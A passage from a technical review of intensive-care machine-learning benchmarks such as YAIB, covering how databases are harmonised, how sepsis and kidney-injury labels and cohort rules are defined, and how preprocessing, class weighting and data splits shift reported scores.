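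Missing data can also change a label. YAIB's sepsis rule requires a culture, a test in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from a body fluid. HiRID has no culture data and eICU's are unreliable, so in these two databases antibiotics alone count as a suspected infection. A patient who received antibiotics for a week without a culture can therefore count as septic in Bern but not in Boston, even though the sepsis rates of the four databases look similar.

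### Adding drugs and new hospitals

*Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev et al., 2024) extended ricu to fill many of these gaps. Its dictionary has 141 variables: 6 fixed, 80 observations and 55 treatments. The twelve drugs or drug groups that matter most in intensive care, such as norepinephrine and propofol, have both a dose rate and a marker for whether the patient was receiving them. The others, including antibiotics and insulin, have only the marker.

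Mapping drugs takes far more work than mapping blood tests. Norepinephrine alone has 64 codes across the nine databases, 41 of them in eICU, and antibiotics have 1,173. Burger and colleagues made this manageable by grouping drugs with similar effects. Grouping also gives the hospitals more variables in common, since two hospitals may use different sedatives for the same purpose. They left out MIMIC-III's prescriptions table because it shows what doctors ordered rather than what patients received.

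Burger and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found adding drug variables can make predictions worse, and that little research had looked into why. One possible reason is that a model learns one hospital's prescribing habits. Their dataset makes it possible to test this explanation, which YAIB's default variables do not.

The dataset also adds three ICU databases, one from Salzburg and two from China, and emergency patients from MIMIC-IV-ED. Burger and colleagues put the increase at 200,000 stays, from around 400,000 in YAIB to over 600,000. However, their counts per database after extraction total about 583,000, of which 177,714 are emergency visits. The three new ICU databases contribute only about 40,000 stays. The Asian data are also limited. One of the Chinese databases is from a children's ICU where the average age is under one year, and the other has 2,790 admissions, all from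 one hospital in Zigong.

The collection also includes MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, so some patients may appear twice. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), which builds on a later version of the collection with nine ICU databases, avoids the overlap by keeping only the 34,154 MIMIC-III stays from the old record system, which date from 2001 to 2008. Anyone who pools the two databases should do the same.

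Other teams have had trouble getting the harmonised data. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained a general model, ICareFM, on an enlarged version in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, and the full preprint appeared in April 2026. In May 2026 the project's page still described a one-click download from PhysioNet as work in progress, and it had "tbd" in place of links to the extended ricu and a Python version. Until these are released, teams that want the treatment variables have to repeat much of the mapping, and they probably won't end up with identical variables.

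### Event streams and MEDS

A different approach is to standardise the layout of the data but keep the original codes. The best-known format that does this is the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), which stores a patient's record as a list of events. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of models for health records, describes each event as having a patient identifier, a time and a code, plus a number, text or unit where available. A heart rate of 88 in MIMIC-IV becomes one line with the code 220045 and the value 88.

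Converting a database to MEDS doesn't require choosing variables in advance, so drugs, ventilator settings and rare tests are all kept. Each event also keeps its own time, so the data don't need a time grid. Software written for MEDS can read any database in the format. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) lists several such tools, including the shared benchmark MEDS-DEV.

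The drawback is that the code 220045 means nothing in another hospital. The codes in eICU would be unknown to a model trained on the Boston data. An older standard, OMOP, goes further than MEDS by translating local codes into shared vocabularies, but this only partly solves the problem. *MedRep* (2025) compared general hospital records in OMOP form and found that 19% of the codes in a dataset from Stanford, and 36% of those in one from Seoul, did not occur in MIMIC-IV. These gaps come partly from real differences in care and partly from hospitals choosing different codes for the same thing.

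Labels need less mapping than inputs do. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that splits a task into two parts. The first lists the few local codes the task depends on, and the second sets the rules, which are the same everywhere. For death in hospital, the first part needs only the codes for admission, discharge and death. The rules might be, for example, that the model uses data from the first 24 hours and that stays under 48 hours are excluded. A hospital with private data can fill in its three codes and run the same task without sharing any records. Its labels are then comparable with those from other hospitals, but its models still use inputs in local codes.

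*TWICE* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the course of ICU patients, which its developers tested on MIMIC-IV and eICU. Published software converted both databases to MEDS, but to make the inputs comparable, the developers still had to map the bedside measurements, laboratory results and drug orders to the codes of the hospital system where they had built the model. They did not map procedures, imaging orders or diagnoses. Two of the 19 tasks had no positive cases in either database.

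MEDS is probably the better choice for comparing models within one hospital, because it discards less data and takes little manual work. Testing a model on a hospital that wasn't in its training data still requires the mapping that ricu's dictionary contains, which MEDS only postpones. Van de Water and colleagues do not expect this manual step ever to be fully avoidable, although language models may reduce the work. The two approaches can also be combined. Burger and colleagues export their harmonised data both as a filled-in table and as a list of events, each with a time, a variable and a value, so a model can use the shared variables without the filled-in table.

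### Checks that expose a bad mapping

A wrong code or unit usually produces a normal-looking column of numbers without stopping the program, so researchers have to check for mistakes.

The simplest check is to plot each variable separately for each database. If the temperatures form two clusters, one near 37 and one near 98, some values still need converting. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports several unit mismatches from mapping eICU to MIMIC-IV. eICU's nurse charting stores each temperature twice, once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit, and some oxygen settings are fractions where MIMIC-IV has percentages. After the corrections, the distributions in the two databases were similar.

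Plausible ranges catch only extreme errors and can delete real data. A range of 0 to 100 would accept an oxygen setting of 0.4 that should read 40. One of Bennett and colleagues' printed examples ends with a heart rate of 0 in the hour the patient died. ricu's range of 0 to 300 keeps this value, but the event-graph study's range for MIMIC-IV, which starts at 10, would remove it.

Researchers should also compare how often each variable appears. eICU has a heart rate every five minutes and MIMIC-IV has about one an hour, so the event-graph study kept only the first eICU value in each hour. Otherwise, a model that uses the number of measurements as an input could treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference in how ill the patients are.

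Published summary figures can contain errors, so they are worth checking. Bennett and colleagues' overview gives the median ICU stay as 2.09 hours in MIMIC-III and 0.99 hours in HiRID. The unit must be days, because the median for HiRID in YAIB is 24 hours. The 2024 overview by Burger and colleagues lists a mean stay of 2.1 days for MIMIC-III and 11 days for MIMIC-IV, although both databases come from the same hospital. The row probably mixes different kinds of average, or ICU stays with hospital stays.

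Outcome rates are the most revealing check, because a label combines many variables and an error in any of them can change its rate. In the same overview, 5.8% of the Zigong patients died, yet the label for death within the next 24 hours is positive in 43% of cases, compared with 5% to 10% in the other databases. The Zigong label almost certainly means something different. Respiratory failure and kidney failure both have a rate of 0% in Zigong, which is not believable for an ICU and suggests that the variables behind the labels are missing. Burger and colleagues report no Zigong scores for these two tasks, but they do for the death label.

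Smaller differences between databases are harder to interpret. In YAIB, 19% of stays in Amsterdam have acute kidney injury, compared with 23% in HiRID, 38% in eICU and 42% in MIMIC-IV. Amsterdam has many patients recovering from planned surgery, so a low rate there makes sense, but differences in how nurses record urine could have the same effect. One way to check is to compute the rate from creatinine alone and again from urine alone. If the creatinine rates are similar across databases but the urine rates are not, the urine mapping is the likely cause.

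In a database with many hospitals, the rates should be checked separately for each hospital. YAIB drops the eICU hospitals that have no patient with kidney injury or sepsis, on the assumption that they did not record the necessary data. This filter is weak because a single recorded case is enough to keep a hospital in. *TWICE* instead required at least half of a hospital's stays to have a heart rate and at least half to have named drug orders, and only 133 of the 208 hospitals passed.

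Even a careful mapping will not make the hospitals look alike. Burger and colleagues projected their harmonised data onto a two-dimensional map with one point per time step, and the points still clustered by hospital. Some of this clustering reflects real differences in patients and treatment between countries. Mapping errors are easier to tell apart from real differences where the patients should hardly differ, such as before and after MIMIC-III's hospital changed its record system in 2008. If a variable's average jumps in that year, a faulty code is a more likely cause than a change in the patients.

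## Defining the patients and the outcome

Once the databases share variables and units, a benchmark needs rules for which ICU stays to include and for what counts as the outcome. Most papers describe these rules in a few lines, but the choice of rules can change a score more than the choice of model does.

### YAIB's exclusion rules

YAIB starts with every ICU stay of an adult and drops a stay on any of four grounds:

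- the recorded times make no sense, for example because the discharge comes before the admission
- the stay lasted less than six hours
- fewer than four separate hours contain a measurement
- the record has a 12-hour stretch without any measurement

The rules on missing measurements mostly remove faulty records, but they apply to the stay as a whole. A patient with a 12-hour gap on day five is removed from the cohort, including the data from days one to four, when nobody could have known the gap would occur. This probably affects few patients, though longer stays have more time for such a gap to occur.

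YAIB then adds rules for every task except remaining length of stay. For ICU mortality, it keeps only stays of at least 30 hours. For sepsis and acute kidney injury, it excludes patients whose condition began before the ICU stay or in its first six hours, because a model would have little data and no time to warn anyone. It also excludes eICU hospitals that never recorded a case of the condition. For kidney function, it requires a stay of at least 48 hours and a creatinine test on the second day.

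The table gives the resulting cohorts for the three tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. The percentages are shares of stays, not of hours.

| Database | ICU mortality | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 10,535 stays, 15.8% | 20,290 stays, 18.6% | 18,184 stays, 4.2% |
| eICU | 113,382 stays, 5.5% | 164,791 stays, 37.9% | 123,864 stays, 4.7% |
| HiRID | 12,859 stays, 8.5% | 31,772 stays, 23.2% | 29,894 stays, 6.6% |
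| MIMIC-IV | 52,045 stays, 7.3% | 66,032 stays, 41.7% | 67,056 stays, 5.6% |

Van de Water and colleagues print the HiRID death rate as 8.2%, but their own counts (1,097 deaths in 12,859 stays) give 8.5%.

The 30-hour rule excludes a much larger share of stays from some databases than from others. About 68% of MIMIC-IV's stays remain after the mortality exclusions, but only 38% of HiRID's, because half of HiRID's patients leave within a day. YAIB's mortality task also leaves out 965 (47%) of the 2,062 deaths that Yèche and colleagues count in the whole HiRID database, and most of these patients died in their first 24 hours. A good score on this task is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise the patients who die soonest.

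In eICU, the sepsis cohort is about 41,000 stays smaller than the kidney injury cohort, probably because of the hospital filter. Many eICU hospitals have poor drug records, and a patient with no recorded antibiotics cannot meet the sepsis rule.

### The sepsis rule

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to derive the label from other entries in the record. YAIB follows Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition from 2016, which requires a suspected infection together with a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. The code works through five steps:

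1. Find a course of antibiotics. It counts only if the patient received antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for three days, or until death. This leaves out the short preventive courses that are common after surgery.
2. Pair the course with a culture. The culture must come no more than 24 hours after the first antibiotic, or the antibiotic no more than 72 hours after the culture. The earlier of the two is the time of suspected infection. In HiRID and eICU, the antibiotics alone set this time.
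3. Compute the SOFA score for each hour and compare it with the lowest score of the previous 24 hours.
4. Look for a rise of at least 2 points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. The first such rise is the onset of sepsis.
5. Label the hours. An hour is positive if the onset is at most six hours away.

Suppose a patient has a SOFA score of 3 on arrival, and at hour 22 their blood pressure drops and the score reaches 5. Doctors take a blood culture at hour 28, start antibiotics at hour 30 and continue them for a week. The suspected infection dates from hour 28, the onset from hour 22, and the label turns positive at hour 16.

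If the culture finds nothing and the doctors stop the antibiotics on the second day, the patient counts as never having had sepsis, even though every measurement up to hour 22 is the same. The label can depend on the patient's condition, the doctors' decisions and events several days after onset. A model that learns to predict it partly learns to predict who will receive a full course of antibiotics. Without the exception for patients who die, the rule would count the quickest sepsis deaths as negatives.

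### The kidney injury rule

For acute kidney injury, YAIB uses the 2012 criteria of KDIGO, an international organisation that writes guidelines on kidney disease. A patient meets them by any one of three routes:

- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its lowest value of the past seven days
- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours
- urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for at least six hours

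These are the thresholds for stage 1, the mildest of three stages, and YAIB counts stage 1 and above as positive. A rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 1.1 mg/dL is enough, although it is only 1.4 times the baseline. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 in someone with long-standing kidney disease also qualifies, although it is an increase of only 10%. The low threshold helps to explain why 42% of the stays in MIMIC-IV are positive. Predicting this label is a different problem from predicting which patients will need dialysis.

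The baseline is also a problem, because the rule needs an earlier creatinine value and many patients have none from before their admission. Suppose a patient's creatinine was normally 0.9 but had already risen to 2.0 on arrival. The lowest recorded value is then 2.0, and if creatinine stays at that level, neither creatinine criterion will detect the kidney injury. The patient stays in the cohort as a negative unless their urine output meets the criterion for injury.

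### How a minimum stay changes a mortality score

YAIB and the Bern benchmark of Yèche and colleagues both make their mortality predictions after 24 hours, but YAIB requires a stay of at least 30 hours and the Bern benchmark requires only 24. Van de Water and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by running their own HiRID task under both rules. The results below are for the GRU, on a scale of 100.

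| Version of the task | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| YAIB, stays of at least 30 hours | 84.8 | 39.4 |
| YAIB, stays of at least 24 hours | 88.2 | 46.1 |
| Bern benchmark, stays of at least 24 hours | 90.0 | 60.3 |

Changing the cohort rule closes 3.4 points of the 5.2-point AUROC gap between YAIB and the Bern benchmark (65%), but only 6.7 points of the 20.9-point AUPRC gap (32%). Van de Water and colleagues put the rule's contribution at about half, which is a fair average but doesn't show how much the contribution differs between the two metrics.

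The rest of the AUPRC gap probably comes from the drug variables and finer time steps. The remaining 1.8 points of AUROC could be due to chance alone, since the Bern test set contains only about 185 deaths. Adding the drugs before changing the cohort might also alter the share of the difference attributed to each change.

The 24-hour rule makes the task easier because it includes patients whose stay is nearly over when the model makes its prediction. Someone who goes to an ordinary ward at hour 25 has usually had their lines removed and their drugs stopped by hour 24. Someone who dies at hour 25 may already have a collapsing blood pressure, or the staff may have withdrawn treatment after talking to the family. In both cases the data already contain signs of the outcome, so correct predictions improve the model's score but come too late to help anyone. This leakage comes from the cohort rule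 rather than the input variables, which are all legitimate measurements from the first 24 hours.

Yèche and colleagues have 14,962 admissions longer than 24 hours, of which 8.38% end in death. That is about 2,100 more stays and 160 more deaths than in YAIB's 30-hour cohort. The death rate is nearly the same, so prevalence can't explain the higher AUPRC, and the additional patients must be easy to predict.

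If each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the patient who died the higher risk. With these counts, about a quarter of the pairs in the larger cohort include at least one added patient. If the model ranked the other pairs exactly as well as before, it would have to rank about 98% of the new pairs correctly to raise the AUROC from 84.8 to 88.2. That is implausibly high, so the larger cohort probably helped in other ways too, such as by providing more training data. The two pipelines also differ in their other exclusions, so the counts are only approximately comparable.

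Including patients who are easy to classify raises scores outside intensive care as well. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model from Epic, a vendor of hospital record systems, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, where doctors would most need the help. Emergency department visits that ended without admission made up 68% of all visits, and few of those patients had sepsis.

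YAIB's 30-hour rule also has a drawback. A hospital that runs the model at hour 24 doesn't know who will still be there at hour 30, so it has to score everyone in the unit, including the patients YAIB removed. The benchmark score therefore describes performance on a group that the hospital can't identify at hour 24. The rule is still the better default for comparing models, because it tests how well they predict an outcome at least six hours away. Papers on a hospital tool should report results with and without the rule, as van de Water and colleagues did here.

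### Three definitions of sepsis on the same database

In their sepsis experiment, van de Water and colleagues changed the label instead of the minimum stay. They trained the same models on MIMIC-IV with three definitions of sepsis. The first is YAIB's default, the second comes from *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021), and the third is the narrowest. The 2021 study found sepsis in 17.1% of 156,309 ICU admissions from five databases.

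| Definition | Stays with sepsis | Lead of the GRU over LightGBM in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| YAIB default | 5.6% | 3.3 points |
| 2021 multi-site study | 16.7% | 8.5 points |
| Narrow definition | 3.7% | 27.0 points |

The broad definition triples the number of patients with sepsis, probably in large part because it lacks the three-day rule for antibiotics. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the GRU's lead grows eightfold from one definition to another, so changing the label does more than make the task equally harder or easier for both models.

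A 27-point gap between two competent methods is hard to attribute to network design. The narrow label may follow a pattern over time that the GRU can detect but LightGBM's summary features erase, or the trees may have trained poorly on so few positive hours. Researchers who find a gap this large should look for the cause before reporting it.

The scores for the default definition also differ between this experiment and Van de Water and colleagues' main results table. The 3.3-point lead should therefore be compared only with the other two leads in the experiment.

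Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, examined a smaller change, in the definition of sepsis onset. Sepsis-3 doesn't specify an onset time, and researchers have used the time of organ failure (the rise in SOFA), the time of suspected infection, or the earlier of the two. YAIB uses organ failure. Cohen and colleagues tried all three on MIMIC-III, using LightGBM, an LSTM and a Cox model to predict sepsis six hours ahead. A Cox model is a survival analysis method that estimates how each variable raises or lowers the rate of an event.

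| Sepsis begins at | LightGBM | LSTM | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| The earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

LightGBM performs best in every row. But its AUROC under the "earlier of the two" rule (0.829) is lower than that of the Cox model, the weakest of the three, under the "suspected infection" rule (0.844). If two teams had each published one of these results, a reader comparing the numbers would wrongly choose the Cox model.

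Much of this effect comes from the cohort. Cohen and colleagues exclude patients who develop sepsis in their first four hours in the unit, so a rule that sets onset earlier excludes more patients. Consider a patient whose organs fail at hour two and whose doctors first suspect an infection at hour ten. The "earlier of the two" rule excludes this patient, while the "suspected infection" rule keeps a patient who is probably an easy case, since the organ failure is already in the data.

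Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing the same early cases under every rule, to separate the effect of the label from that of the cohort. The difference between the LSTM's best and worst scores shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2, and LightGBM's from 4.0 to 2.2. The label still matters, but for the LSTM the choice of patients matters far more. The test sets held only 140 to 317 admissions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

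The models kept the same order throughout Cohen and colleagues' experiment, while the gaps between models changed greatly in YAIB's. One reason may be that Cohen and colleagues varied only the timing, while YAIB's three definitions identify different patients as having sepsis. LightGBM beat the recurrent network in Cohen and colleagues' experiment on MIMIC-III, where it received 75 derived variables, including features designed to capture the shape of a time series, but it lost to the GRU in YAIB, where it received only plain summary features.

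Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions from the Epic model against three definitions of sepsis. One was Sepsis-3, and the model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. US health agencies use the other two, one to judge the quality of hospital care and one to count cases.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
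| Case counting (Adult Sepsis Event) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varies by 9 points across sepsis labels, although the predictions are identical. The model scores highest on SEP-1 by AUROC and on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC, partly because some labels are more common than others.

No one can predict whether a broader definition will raise or lower a model's score. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 systematic review, notes that a broad label gives a model more positive cases to learn from, but that the added patients may be less ill and harder to distinguish from the rest. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found higher scores when the label came from billing codes than when it came from Sepsis-3. The proposed explanation is that billing codes correspond to cases doctors have already confirmed,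 while Sepsis-3 requires the model to detect an earlier and less obvious stage. If so, the model with the lower score may be more useful because it detects sepsis earlier.

### When the definition itself changes

The medical definitions behind these labels are also being revised. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updated the score's thresholds and added forms of organ support that were rare or did not exist when the original appeared in 1996. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to 74,615 patients with a suspected infection in MIMIC-IV, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb.

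The two scores agreed on whether a patient had sepsis in 89.6% of cases. The old score alone flagged 3.5% of patients and the new score alone 6.8%. Switching to the new score would remove the sepsis label from about one in fourteen of the patients who had it under the old score, and about one in eight of the patients labelled under the new score would not have had it under the old one. The patients flagged by only one score were not simply false alarms, since 8.3% of those flagged only by the old score and 9.2% of those flagged only by the new one died in the ICU, compared with 6.7% of patients flagged by neither.

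For hourly prediction, the timing of sepsis onset matters as much as the number of patients with sepsis. Among patients who had sepsis under both scores, the onset fell in the same hour for only 61%. With a six-hour horizon, moving the onset by three hours changes the labels of several hours on either side. SOFA-2 also divides urine output by body weight, so a wrong weight, or a default of 75 kg, could now alter a sepsis label as well as a kidney injury label.

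KDIGO is also revising its criteria, with a draft of the first major update since 2012 open for public review until 11 May 2026 (KDIGO, 2026). According to KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* page, the revised definitions add structural biomarkers, which indicate damage to kidney tissue, to the existing measures of kidney function. YAIB's 39 laboratory tests include no such biomarker, so a benchmark on the old records could apply the new definitions only in part.

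A benchmark's maintainers can keep the old label so that scores remain comparable, or adopt the new one so that the task matches current medicine. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both SOFA versions during the transition, which would also suit benchmarks, provided researchers report which version they used for each published score.

### Writing a task down so that others can run it

Code leaves much less room for the variations above than a written description of the sepsis rule, which allows all of them. YAIB publishes its rules as R scripts that depend on ricu. ACES, the tool by Xu and colleagues that separates a task's local codes from its rules, instead uses a short text file that a reader can check without knowing how to program.

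After the list of events and their local codes, the file defines a trigger, the event that starts a possible case, and a set of time windows around it. Each window has a start, an end and any conditions on the events inside it. In Xu and colleagues' example for death in hospital, the trigger is an admission. The input window runs from the start of the record to 24 hours after the trigger and must contain at least five events. A second window covers the first 48 hours and must not contain a discharge, death or new admission. The target window runs from hour 48 to the next discharge or death, and whichever comes first determines the label.

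The program finds every trigger in the data, counts the named events in each window and discards cases that don't meet every condition. It returns a table with the patient, prediction time and label for each remaining case.

In this format, a single number sets the cohort rule that matters so much on HiRID. Changing it from 48 hours to 30 gives a six-hour gap like YAIB's, and changing it to 24 gives the leaky version. To predict death in the ICU, the user would also replace the hospital admission and discharge codes with those for the unit. Two teams can compare their files line by line to see exactly where their tasks differ. Older tools such as ATLAS also let researchers define cohorts, but only on databases in the OMOP format.

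A shared file ensures that everyone runs the same rule, but the rule can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues ran nine example tasks on a portion of MIMIC-IV with 47,954 patients. Predicting death within 30 days of discharge produced 68,547 cases from 28,416 patients (about 2.4 each), while predicting readmission within 30 days of discharge produced 464,821 cases from 18,908 patients (about 25 each). Both tasks should start from a discharge, and few patients are discharged 25 times, so the readmission rule probably triggers on some more frequent event. This problem is visible only in the counts, and it would let patients with many such events dominate the training data.

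Complex labels are also harder to express this way. None of the nine examples is sepsis or acute kidney injury. The format counts events in time windows, but no database records a rise of 2 points over the lowest SOFA score of the past 24 hours as an event. Someone has to compute the score first and add the rises to the record as events, which again requires shared code. Xu and colleagues plan to support more complex events and labelling rules. For now, ACES suits death, readmission and other outcomes that the hospital records directly, while sepsis labels still depend on packages like ricu.

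### What to ask of a paper

The first thing to look for is runnable code for the rule, along with the version of every package it uses. The version matters because the code can change while the rule stays the same. *YAIB cohorts*, the public code for YAIB's patient groups, warns that bug fixes in the ricu package may make newly extracted cohorts differ slightly from the published ones. A team that reruns the code and gets 52,100 stays instead of 52,045 has probably done nothing wrong, but a team that gets 60,000 should find out why before comparing scores.

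A paper should also list how many stays each exclusion removes, in the order the exclusions are applied. The final cohort size alone does not show, for example, that a mortality task leaves out nearly half of the deaths, or that a filter meant for a handful of hospitals removed tens of thousands of stays. YAIB's code prints this list, so papers that use YAIB can easily include it.

Finally, the paper should state how often the outcome occurs, by stay and by prediction, and name the group that each percentage refers to. For example, Yèche and colleagues report that 4.3% of circulatory failure labels are positive in the training set in one table, and 1.4% overall in another. For respiratory failure the figures are 38.3% and 8.6%. The label descriptions match, so a reader cannot tell which figure applies to the scores. An AUPRC of 35 would be about 8 times what random guessing achieves at the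 higher circulatory figure and 25 times at the lower one.

If an outcome has several accepted definitions, as sepsis does, results under only one of them are weak evidence that one model is better. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a good early warning system should consistently outperform other systems. Researchers can test this by retraining every model under a second published definition and reporting both sets of scores, even if their own model does worse in one.

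## Preparing the inputs, splitting the data and training

After a benchmark fixes the patients and the label, researchers still have to turn a table with many missing values into model inputs, choose which patients to train on, and tune each model's hyperparameters. These choices can change which model performs best, but papers often describe them in a single paragraph or leave them to the code.

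### YAIB's default procedure

YAIB prepares the hourly table of measurements in five steps:

1. It scales each variable by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this, platelet counts in the hundreds could swamp lactate values of 1 or 2.
2. It adds a marker for each variable that shows whether a given hour has a real measurement.
3. It carries the last measured value forward until the next measurement.
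4. It fills the hours before the first measurement with the variable's mean among the training patients.
5. For logistic regression, the elastic net and LightGBM, it adds the summary features.

Suppose a patient's creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL at hour 2 and 1.5 at hour 14, and the training mean is 1.3. Ignoring scaling, hours 0 and 1 get the value 1.3, hours 2 to 13 get 0.9, and later hours get 1.5. The summary features after 24 hours are a minimum of 0.9, a maximum of 1.5, a mean of 1.2 and a count of 2. The count has to come from the original measurements, because every patient has 24 values after filling.

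Step 4 uses the mean of the training patients because the test patients stand in for future patients, whose data a hospital wouldn't have yet. Computing the mean over all patients leaks information about the test patients into the inputs. With tens of thousands of stays, the leak from one mean has a tiny effect. The effect can be large for steps that use the outcome, such as picking the 20 variables that best separate deaths from survivors, so it's safest to fit every step on the training patients alone.

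Filling forward also avoids a second kind of leak. A straight line between the two creatinine values would look more natural, but its value at hour 8 would depend on a test from hour 14. This would be harmless for a single prediction at hour 24, but hourly predictions made before hour 14 would use information from the future.

Filling forward makes a value from 20 hours ago look the same as a fresh one. The markers from step 2 let the model tell them apart, but they also reveal how often staff chose to measure something. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), a study on MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, found that these measurement patterns improved predictions, but the gain varied between settings and was particularly sensitive to changes in when and whether staff took measurements. A paper that tests a model on several hospitals should therefore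 report scores with and without the markers and counts.

### What the summary features are worth

Van de Water and colleagues reran their mortality task without the summary features. The table gives the AUROC on a scale of 100, with the range across the four neural networks (GRU, LSTM, TCN and transformer) for comparison.

| Database | Logistic regression, with and without | LightGBM, with and without | Neural networks |
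|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 83.7, 82.2 | 84.5, 83.5 | 83.7 to 84.1 |
| HiRID | 84.0, 81.8 | 84.5, 82.5 | 84.0 to 84.9 |
| eICU | 84.8, 81.1 | 85.7, 83.5 | 85.4 to 86.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 86.1, 80.2 | 87.7, 85.9 | 86.7 to 87.6 |

With four simple summary features per variable, LightGBM beats all four networks on the Amsterdam and MIMIC-IV databases and is within half a point of the best network on the other two. Without those features, it does worse than every network on all four databases, so a team that left them out could accurately report that deep learning beats gradient boosting at every site.

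The four fixed variables (age, sex, height and weight) matter less. Removing them lowered the transformer's scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points and logistic regression's by 0.5 to 1.8. LightGBM almost certainly lost 1.5 points on MIMIC-IV, falling from 87.7 to 86.2. The published comparison gives its score with all variables as 84.7, which would make the change an improvement, but this is probably a copying error because the score is 87.7 everywhere else in the paper.

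Summary features don't always close the gap. On YAIB's hourly kidney injury task on MIMIC-IV, the GRU reached 90.7, while LightGBM with summary features reached 83.8. One likely reason is that a patient can meet the kidney injury rule through six hours of low urine output, which a mean over the whole stay hides. Features computed over the last six hours would make the test fairer to LightGBM.

The two kinds of task differ in the same way in the Bern benchmark. For death in the ICU, Yèche and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 54.6 for LightGBM with only the current values, the lowest of all their models. Adding summary features raised it to 62.6, above the best network's 61.0. For circulatory failure, predicted every five minutes, the features made almost no difference (38.9 without and 38.8 with), and LightGBM beat every network either way.

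For respiratory failure, the features raised LightGBM's score from 58.5 to 60.4, while the best network scored 59.4. According to the paper's text, LightGBM beat all the networks on both failure tasks using current values alone, but the reported scores support this only for circulatory failure.

### Time resolution, history and class weights

Five-minute steps make a patient's record twelve times as long as hourly steps do. Yèche and colleagues suspected that such long sequences were reducing their networks' performance, so they limited how far back the transformer and the TCN could look.

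For circulatory failure, cutting the early history didn't hurt either network, so neither was using it. The latest values probably contain much of the information needed, since the label depends on lactate, blood pressure and circulation drugs. For respiratory failure, the TCN got steadily worse as its history shrank. The transformer first improved, almost catching up with LightGBM, and then got worse, so some history helped it but more than about 12 hours hurt it.

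They also thinned the inputs from five-minute to hourly steps while keeping one prediction per hour. The TCN and the transformer scored almost the same throughout. The GRU was clearly better than the LSTM on the five-minute grid, but much of its lead disappeared on the hourly one. A ranking of these two networks from the Bern benchmark therefore may not hold in YAIB, which uses hourly steps. The result also slightly weakens the case for dense data, at least for these networks and these two tasks.

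If 8% of patients die, a model can keep its training error low by predicting a low risk for everyone. Researchers often counter this with class weighting, which scales errors in inverse proportion to how common each class is, so a mistake on a patient who died counts about 11 times as much as one on a survivor.

Weighting worsened results on most of the Bern tasks that Yèche and colleagues tried it on. For predicting death, AUPRC fell by 1.3 points with LightGBM and 2.6 with the transformer. For circulatory failure, it fell by 4.2 and 0.9 points respectively. Scores barely changed for respiratory failure, where positive labels are much more common. Weighting helped only in choosing among many diagnosis groups, where it raised balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each group, averaged across groups) by about 4 points.

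YAIB nevertheless trains its networks with balanced weights by default. If the Bern result carries over, YAIB's published AUPRC values for networks may be slightly too low, and a team that adds a new network could gain a point or two just by leaving out the weights. Balancing also distorts predicted risks, because a model trained as if deaths and survivors were equally common overestimates the risk of death in a real unit until someone corrects its output.

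### Splitting by patient, by time and by hospital

The simplest design splits stays at random, but a patient with more than one stay can then appear in both the training and the test data. YAIB's standard configuration allows this because it groups the data by stay, and van de Water and colleagues state that they assume stays are independent. In the MIMIC-IV version behind YAIB's cohorts, 53,090 patients account for 75,652 stays, so about 30% of the stays are return visits.

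If a patient whose creatinine is always around 3 because of long-standing kidney disease has one stay in the training set and another in the test set, both stays will have similar creatinine values and the same age, sex and height. The effect on scores is probably small, but it's easy to avoid by splitting on the patient identifier, which every database in YAIB's main results except HiRID has. Keeping only each patient's first stay also avoids it, but this leaves 65,366 of the 94,458 stays in the current MIMIC-IV and removes later stays, for which a hospital would also want predictions.

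A split by time trains on older patients and tests on newer ones, which is closer to how a hospital would use a model. Such a split is often impossible with public data. HiRID's maintainers removed the admission times to protect privacy, so Yèche and colleagues used a random split but acknowledged that a split by time would be more clinically relevant. MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount but gives a three-year period for each patient, so a coarse split by time is possible.

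A split by time is only valid if it is made before training. An earlier draft of the event-graph paper discussed below reported results on the latest 15% of admissions for models trained on a random sample of all years. The models may have been trained on some of those patients, so the researchers withdrew the result.

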